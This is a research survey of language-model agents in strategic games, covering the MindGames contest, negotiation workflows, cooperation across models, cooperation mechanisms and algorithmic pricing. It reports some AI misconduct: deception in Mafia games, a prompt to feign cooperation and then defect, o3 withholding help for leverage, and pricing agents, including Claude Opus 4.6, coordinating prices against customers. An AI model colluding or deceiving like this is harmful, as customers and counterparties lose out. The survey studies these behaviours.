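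Yuan and colleagues found clearer signs of overfitting. Practising against an expert program raised a model's first-player score from 75 to 88 in tic-tac-toe but lowered it from 31 to 20 in Connect Four. A model that practised Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent scored exactly zero in all five other games, including Leduc Hold'em, another form of poker. Even a very weak player would win occasionally, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers in those games.

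*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B in team games after it had learned the basics from examples. In one version, a single player learned while its teammates stayed fixed, and the larger Gemma 3 27B controlled the opposing team. In the other, the model being trained controlled every player. Early in training, both versions raised the win rate in the training games from 56.7% to about 68%. With longer training, the model trained against the fixed opponent did better in unseen games and learned more steadily. A large language model varies its play more than a tic-tac-toe program does, so there may be no single trick that beats it, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

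The best choice also depends on which opponents the agent will face. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained conventional game-playing programs for the card game Exploding Kittens. Changing how often one program practised against fixed outside opponents instead of copies of itself made it the best against four outsiders, including two language models and a player that moved at random. But it was one of the weakest against the other trained programs. The ranking also changed with the scoring, because some programs beat weak opponents by wide margins while others narrowly beat almost everyone.

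### The MindGames contest

A contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 tested trained, prompted and code-writing agents against each other. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by the organisers and participants, covers 944 agents from 76 teams. The general track combined three games:

- Colonel Blotto, the troop-division game
- a three-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with conversation before each round
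- Codenames, in which one member of a team gives one-word clues to help the other find the right words on a board

The deception track used Secret Mafia. Two of the six players secretly belong to the mafia and eliminate others at night. During the day, everyone discusses who the mafia are and votes someone out.

Each track had a division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and one without a limit. Every agent started with a rating of 25, which rose or fell with its results. The table shows the top three in each division in the final stage.

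| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, small models | In2AI, 34.2 (trained by reinforcement learning) | STARS, 26.8 (writes code, no training) | RLGaming, 25.8 (trained on example games) |
| General, no limit | In2AI, 38.0 (the same trained model) | RLGaming, 37.1 (GPT-5 with prompts) | Odyssean, 34.2 (GPT-5) |
| Mafia, small models | RLGaming, 27.2 (trained, with memory) | Tungsten, 23.8 (prompts with private reasoning) | Odyssean, 18.4 (trained on example reasoning) |
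| Mafia, no limit | Phoebus, 13.9 (two GPT-5-mini agents) | CerebrAI, 7.8 (GPT-5 in a scaffold) | RLGaming, 3.2 (GPT-5-nano in a scaffold) |

In2AI's model, a version of Qwen3-8B, finished ahead of two GPT-5 entries. It led RLGaming by only 0.9 points. The report gives margins of error of about 2.8 points for ratings in the Mafia track, and if those in the general track were similar, the two agents were practically level. This is still a strong result for a model that can run on a single graphics card.

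In2AI trained its model against other models rather than against itself. The first opponent was gpt-oss-120B, an open model that the team prompted to be aggressive, cooperative, unpredictable or analytical. The team later added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other strong models, and kept the earlier opponents. It also chose carefully which moves to reward. In Codenames, the model learns nothing from a good clue if its teammate's reply is unreadable, so the team left such clues out of the training. In Blotto, the reward depended on the share of rounds won as well as the final result.

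#### Scaffolds with and without training

RLGaming gave its small Mafia agent a memory of what each player had said and a running guess about each player's role. The team then measured win rates as it added one part at a time:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 21.7% |
| With a better prompt | 25.0% |
| With memory and deduction added | 16.7% |
| With training on a stronger model's games added | 45.0% |

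The organisers conclude that a small model can't use such a structure until it has practised with it. Tungsten's agent also played worse when it could decide what to remember from turn to turn, which supports this conclusion. But if RLGaming tested each version on 60 games, which would fit all four percentages, the drop was from 15 wins to 10 and could be chance. The team also didn't report results for a trained version without the memory, so training alone might have produced most of the rise to 45%.

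Stronger models did benefit from scaffolds, even without training. Phoebus used one GPT-5-mini agent to estimate the other players' roles and another to choose what to say and do. In the team's own tests, this setup had a win rate of 70.0%, compared with 31.6% for a carefully written prompt. RLGaming's GPT-5-nano agent improved from 52% to 78% with structured notes, explicit beliefs and lessons from earlier games.

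#### Code and a very small network

STARS took second place among the small models without changing any weights. Its agent wrote and ran Python code for parts of the decision, such as finding a legal division of troops in Blotto. The team measured a 22% relative improvement in Blotto over versions without code. Code was less effective at preventing errors in Codenames, where it checked candidate clues against the words to avoid. STARS still gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games, compared with 4 for In2AI.

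Another team used language models only to train the player, a network with 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Qwen3-8B. It won 78.4% of 1,000 Blotto games in the team's own test, though that is weak evidence of how it compares with the contest winners. Learning from the language models raised its win rate against language-model opponents from 46.2% to 55.6%. In a game with a fixed set of numerical moves, a language model may be more useful for training a small player than for playing.

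#### Learning the wrong lesson

RLGaming's agents overfitted to their training games. In Blotto, they learned to counter particular troop allocations, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they tended to defect all the time. The contest encouraged defection because only the player with the highest total won, regardless of how much the players earned together. DeceptionNet, another team, abandoned self-play in Mafia after its agent kept getting worse. Odyssean found that training against one opponent led to overfitting, while training against several made learning unstable.

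#### Winning because others fail

In Secret Mafia, agents earned high ratings partly by avoiding invalid actions. Half of the 882 games in the final stage contained at least one. RLGaming's winning small agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a complete game, which left hardly any time for deception or deduction.

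The problem was milder in Codenames, where an illegal clue ended 39% of games. In Blotto, the top three small agents made no errors in 446 games, so their ratings are a better measure of strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma also had no recorded errors, partly because its choices are simple and partly because the software replaced every invalid answer with cooperation.

#### Reluctance to lie

Several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as mafia. The organisers attribute this to the models' earlier training on human feedback, which favours truthful answers. In RLGaming's tests with GPT-5-nano, the agent still won 88% to 96% of its games as mafia with every version of the scaffold. As a villager, it won only 16% at first and 60% with the full scaffold, so working out who was lying was harder for it than hiding its own role.

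*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) also found that language models deceive well. A language model read transcripts of Mafia games and guessed who the mafia were, and it was worse at identifying artificial mafia players than human ones. People might have spotted the artificial players more easily. Players can also mislead others without lying, for example by staying vague or steering suspicion towards someone else, so a player reluctant to lie may still be hard to catch.

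Training models to win could weaken their reluctance to lie, because a lie that helps win a game earns the same reward as any other good move. Prompts can also encourage deception directly. The instructions for RLGaming's GPT-5 entry, which came second in the general track, included cooperating early in the Prisoner's Dilemma to build trust, then defecting.

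## Who gains when one side or both sides use a method

When both negotiators followed Hua and colleagues' fair-division workflow, they always reached a deal and captured nearly all the available value. But someone who sends an agent into a market can't choose whether the other side's agent uses the workflow too. *Game-theoretic LLM* therefore also pairs each model using the workflow with an unaided copy of itself, over the same 44 sets of books, hats and balls. Alice speaks first, and the table shows her average points followed by Bob's.

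| | Neither uses it | Only Alice uses it | Only Bob uses it | Both use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.55, 5.57 | 4.88, 6.57 | 6.39, 5.70 | 5.93, 6.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.80, 4.38 | 3.66, 6.18 | 5.75, 4.14 | 5.93, 6.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.68, 3.02 | 5.09, 5.53 | 4.86, 4.57 | 5.82, 6.50 |

In all six one-sided pairings, the player with the workflow scored lower than the copy without it. Hua and colleagues attribute this to fairness, because the workflow seeks divisions that leave neither side envious, while the copy without it can hold out for more.

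An agent may still benefit from the workflow when it scores less than its opponent, because its owner cares whether it scores more than it would have without the workflow. By that measure, Opus gained as both Alice and Bob. GPT-4o gained as Alice (from 2.80 to 3.66) and lost slightly as Bob (from 4.38 to 4.14). Sonnet lost as Alice (from 5.55 to 4.88), and its score as Bob stayed about the same.

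The gains came from reaching more deals rather than better ones. Two unaided copies of Opus agreed in only 21 of the 44 negotiations, but in 40 when Alice had the workflow. Failed talks earn nothing, so the extra deals raised Alice's overall score, although her average per completed deal was about 5.6 points in both cases. For GPT-4o, that average was 4.4 without the workflow and 4.5 with it. Sonnet already agreed in 42 of 44 negotiations without the workflow, which left little room for more deals, and its average per deal fell from 5.8 to 5.0 with it. In Bob's seat, the average per deal fell for all three models.

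The unaided partner also gained more than the user every time. When GPT-4o used the workflow as Alice, for example, its score rose by 0.86 and Bob's by 1.80. A company that buys such a negotiating aid may therefore help the other side more than itself.

### Is adoption a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Whether to use the workflow is itself a strategic choice. For Sonnet, the results make this table:

| | Bob uses it | Bob doesn't |
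|---|---|---|
| Alice uses it | 5.93, 6.16 | 4.88, 6.57 |
| Alice doesn't | 6.39, 5.70 | 5.55, 5.57 |

Alice scores higher without the workflow, whether or not Bob uses it. If Alice uses it, Bob also scores higher without it. Hua and colleagues conclude that neither will use it, although both would score higher if both did, and they call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Their conclusion depends on a number that appears to be a misprint. Their adoption table gives Bob 5.07 for using the workflow when Alice doesn't, which is less than the 5.57 he gets without it. The results table for the same experiment gives him 5.70, and only that figure matches the table's combined score of 12.09. If 5.70 is correct, Bob does better by using the workflow when Alice doesn't, and the only equilibrium is for Bob to use it and Alice not to. There is then no dilemma, because together they earn 12.09 points, the same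 as when both use it. Alice gets 0.46 more than she would in that case, and Bob gets 0.46 less.

Bob's advantage in that cell is only 0.13 points, though, which could easily be chance. The seats are also unequal, since even the best possible divisions would give Alice 5.82 points on average and Bob 6.66. An owner who has to decide before knowing which seat the agent will get can average the results over both seats. Against an opponent who uses the workflow, Sonnet then earns 6.48 points without it and 6.05 with it. Against an opponent who doesn't, Sonnet earns 5.56 without it and 5.29 with it. Each side therefore does better without the workflow whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both used it than if neither did, which is again a prisoner's dilemma.

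For GPT-4o and Opus, the only equilibrium is for both players to use the workflow. These models often failed to reach a deal without it, and they gained more from reaching one than they lost through concessions.

### Talking before choosing

Being harder to talk round is not always an advantage either. One of the ten games in *Game-theoretic LLM* is about two firms that each choose one of six output levels. The more they produce, the lower the price. These are the two levels that matter most:

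| | Column produces at level 2 | Column produces at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Row produces at level 2 | 7, 7 | 5, 10 |
| Row produces at level 3 | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |

In equilibrium, both firms choose level 3, but both would earn more at level 2. Each model made 20 choices over ten runs. After four rounds of messages, the number of cooperative choices rose from 5 to 11 for Sonnet, from 0 to 8 for GPT-4o and from 4 to 16 for Opus. For the reasoning model o1, it rose only from 4 to 5.

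Talk had a stronger effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without it, every model ended in mutual defection in at least nine of ten runs. After talking, the three standard models did so in at most one run, but o1 still did in nine. The workflow almost cancelled this effect. With it, all four models ended in mutual defection in nine or ten runs even after talking. In the game of the two firms, the standard models reached the equilibrium after talking in six or seven of ten runs with the workflow and in at most one without the workflow.

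Hua and colleagues treat the drift towards cooperation as a weakness, because the models trusted promises that nothing enforced. This is a fair criticism for a single player in a single round, since defecting is a dominant strategy and a cooperator whose partner breaks a promise gets nothing. But when both players would have kept their word, the workflow cuts each one's payoff from 3 points to 1, even though this is counted as an improvement. In the game with two firms, customers pay more when both firms hold back output, so equilibrium play is worse for the firms but better for their customers. A score that only counts equilibria doesn't measure these differences in who gains.

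### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

o1 was not the only reasoning model that resisted cooperating. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared standard and reasoning models from four companies in single-round games, 100 times each. In their public goods game, four players can each contribute to a common pool, which doubles and goes back to all four in equal shares. A player who contributes one point therefore gets half a point back, and so does each of the others.

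| Standard / reasoning model | Cooperated in Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Ordinary prompting had a similar effect. When GPT-4o had to work through 15 reasoning steps before deciding, its contributions to the public good fell from 96% to 33%.

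Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and shared in what GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players averaged 740. If every owner chose o1 because it earns more in mixed groups, they would all earn much less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

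In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference when players could also pay to reward or punish each other. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 on average and GPT-4o 13.7, compared with 9.2 for o1-preview and 5.4 for o1-mini. However, o3-mini contributed more at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest (12.6 tokens against 9.3), yet it earned less (37.0 per round against 43.7). The 37.0 figure is below the 40 tokens each player would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment may be the reason, since each token spent on it takes three from the target.

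Newer results make it doubtful that reasoning is the cause. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's reasoning ability did. The small drop for Claude in Li and Shirado's table is consistent with this. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models almost always defected in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the defectors, which seems to conflict with the high rates for Anthropic's models in the other study. The instructions may explain this, because Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which in a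 single round is close to telling it to defect.

Reasoning models may follow incentives more closely. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than standard models did. Unlike the standard models, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was best for each player. But *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes models that withheld help even though they would have lost nothing by helping. One of them, o3, seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation, since its private reasoning in those runs contained 373 uses of words such as "leverage" and "negotiate".

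### Changing the game instead of the players

If models follow incentives, prompting them to be kinder is unreliable, since any owner can remove the prompt. Economists suggest changing the game so that cooperating is in selfish players' interest. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this. The examples below use the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

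Repetition lets players punish defection. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, and each player uses a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. The game lasts five rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns an average of 15 points. Defecting at once earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 9. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. The players also mustn't know which round is the last, because they would defect in it and, by backward induction, in every round before it. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large drifted towards defection at the end of ten-round games.

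Reputation extends this to players who keep changing partners. Each player sees the new partner's record and can refuse to cooperate with someone who has defected. But punishing a defector also puts a defection on the punisher's record, so later partners need to know whom the punisher defected against.

A mediator is a third party that players can ask to choose for them, and it announces its rule in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both ask, and defects for a player who asks alone. Then Row never does worse by asking than by not asking. If Column has asked, Row gets 3 by asking too and at most 1 otherwise. If Column has not asked, the mediator defects for Row, which is Row's best choice anyway.

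A contract changes the payoffs. If both players agree that a defector gives the other player 3 points, a lone defector keeps only 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. A lone cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. The two owners who must post the bike and the cash could do the same by each putting down a deposit that goes to the other if they don't send their item.

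Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four can support cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine which one the models will reach. They tested six models in all combinations in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. For mediators and contracts, the models wrote their own proposals and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

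| | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The margins of error are as large as 0.14, so neighbouring rows may be in the wrong order, but the gap between reputation and contracts is too large to dismiss. The most encouraging result is in the last column, where competition drives out defectors when there is repetition, a mediator or contracts. Without a mechanism, it drives out whatever cooperation there was.

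Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. Mediators scored lower at first because GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often didn't let the mediator decide for them, even when its rule was sound.

All six models earned more under contracts than without any mechanism, but the gains were unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts move points between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. The software enforced every payment automatically, whereas a real marketplace would have to arrange enforcement.

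Reputation worked badly because the models were quick to punish and slow to reward. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Shorter records led to more cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), longer memory also reduced cooperation in repeated play for some models. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in one dilemma when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80, while Gemma 3 12B almost always cooperated regardless of memory length.

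### When the customers pay for cooperation

Repetition can also help two sellers keep prices high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. The researchers prompted them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the rival. Prices still settled above the competitive level, which is the equilibrium price when sellers meet only once. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

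Avoiding price wars was part of the reason the agents' prices were high. Fish and colleagues stopped runs partway through and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then charged more than it had with its own notes. When the prompt mentioned that lower prices increase the number of units sold, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. When only one of the two agents had this prompt, it charged less than its rival and earned more. The rival's higher price mostly benefited the agent with the prompt, much as the fair-division workflow had mostly benefited the copy that didn't use it.

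Agents that can exchange messages may coordinate prices more directly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by the testing company Andon Labs about Claude Opus 4.6 running a simulated vending business. The model proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

High prices are less stable when the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) first worked out in theory what should make a grim trigger between sellers fail. A seller who cares only about today's profit has no reason to fear later punishment, and a seller who can't see the rival's past prices can't tell when to punish. The researchers then ran agents built on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

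| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The results mostly follow the theory, although three sellers charged higher prices than two did. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues see a case for limiting the data that competitors share and for keeping a variety of pricing programs in a market. The opposite advice would apply to two honest traders, since they benefit from seeing each other's records.

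The way a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two agents selling identical goods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. When both agents saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every period, they kept prices high. When both saw only a summary of their own profits and revised a set of price probabilities every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator therefore could not tell how an agent will behave in a market by checking only its prompt and model.

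Bichler and colleagues also tested what happens when only one seller uses a language model. Conventional learning programs that see only their own profits can take between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. The seller with the language model earned more than these programs by undercutting them while they were still learning, so its customers paid less than the rival charged. Most of this advantage disappeared against programs that used the other seller's price to work out what they would have earned at every other price. A language model can therefore benefit both the seller and customers when only one seller uses it, but when both do, the sellers can gain at customers' expense.
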